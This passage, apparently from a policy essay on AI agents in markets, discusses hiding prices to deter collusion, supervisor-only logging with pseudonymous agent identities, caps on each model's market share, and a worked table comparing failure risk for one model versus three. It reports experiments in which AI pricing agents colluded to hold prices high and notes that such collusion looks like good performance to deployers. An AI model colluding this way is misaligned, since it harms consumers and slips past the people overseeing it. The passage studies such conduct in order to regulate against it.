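At a yearly interest rate of 10%, eight sellers would stop colluding if they took about 17 months to notice a price cut. Two sellers would keep colluding unless they took more than seven years. A delay in noticing price cuts would therefore do little in the markets where collusion is easiest. However, prices fell in the simulations that hid rivals' prices, which suggests that agents may be less consistent than the formula assumes.

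Sending detailed logs only to a supervisor and publishing averages would be safer. Each agent could also have a permanent identity for the supervisor and a changing pseudonym for competitors, so that it could be punished for past collusion but former partners could not easily recognise it. The public would then have to trust the supervisor, since journalists and researchers could not check its work. A shop also could not hide its prices completely from rivals, because customers need to see them and a rival's agent can pose as a customer.

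### Varied models and weaker ones

Regulators could also limit how many of the agents in a critical market run on the same model. In the UK, the finance ministry can already designate a supplier that many financial firms depend on as a critical third party, which lets financial regulators supervise the services it provides to the industry. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. Breeden replied in April that the ministry was still gathering evidence and had not designated any companies. In November, the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

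Supervising a provider may make a shared flaw less likely, but it would not reduce the number of firms that depend on that provider. A limit on that dependence would have to cap each model's share of a market, for example at a third of trading. Deployers could not follow such a rule on their own, because they do not know which models their competitors use. The regulator would need agent identifiers to enforce it, including for tools that run on another company's model under a different name.

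The drawback is that some deployers would have to use a weaker model. Suppose the best model has a flaw that disables all its agents on 1% of days, and the next two models have independent flaws that do so on 2% and 3% of days. The table compares a hundred agents that all use the best model with a hundred split about evenly among the three.

| | Best model only | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | about 2 |
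| Chance that at least 30 agents fail | 1% | 5.9% |
| Chance that more than half fail | 1% | 0.11% |
| Chance that all fail | 1% | 6 in a million |

Whether using a variety of models helps depends on how many agent failures the system can survive. If the system breaks down when more than half of its agents fail, using three models makes a breakdown about nine times less likely. If losing 30 agents is enough to cause a breakdown, using three models makes one almost six times more likely. A regulator would have to know how many failures each system can survive before imposing a limit.

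In the first case, one can also work out when variety is worth its price. The three models cause about one extra failure per day and lower the daily chance of a breakdown by 0.89 percentage points. That is worthwhile if the additional damage from a breakdown is more than

1 / 0.0089 ≈ 112

times the cost of one agent failing. A blackout could easily exceed that, but a few hours of outdated shop prices might not. Individual deployers would still choose the best model, because they would bear the extra failures while everyone shared the benefit.

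Variety among agents is a much less reliable remedy for collusion. Idowu and colleagues recommend it, partly because Keppo and colleagues found that differences between agents reduced collusion. But in the *Institutional AI* experiment without rules, pairs of different models averaged a collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

Deployers could avoid some of the drawbacks by normally using the best model and keeping a different one ready in case the first fails. This would work for a crash like the CrowdStrike outage, which everyone notices at once. It would not help with collusion, because agents that keep prices high appear to be working well, so their deployers would see no reason to switch.
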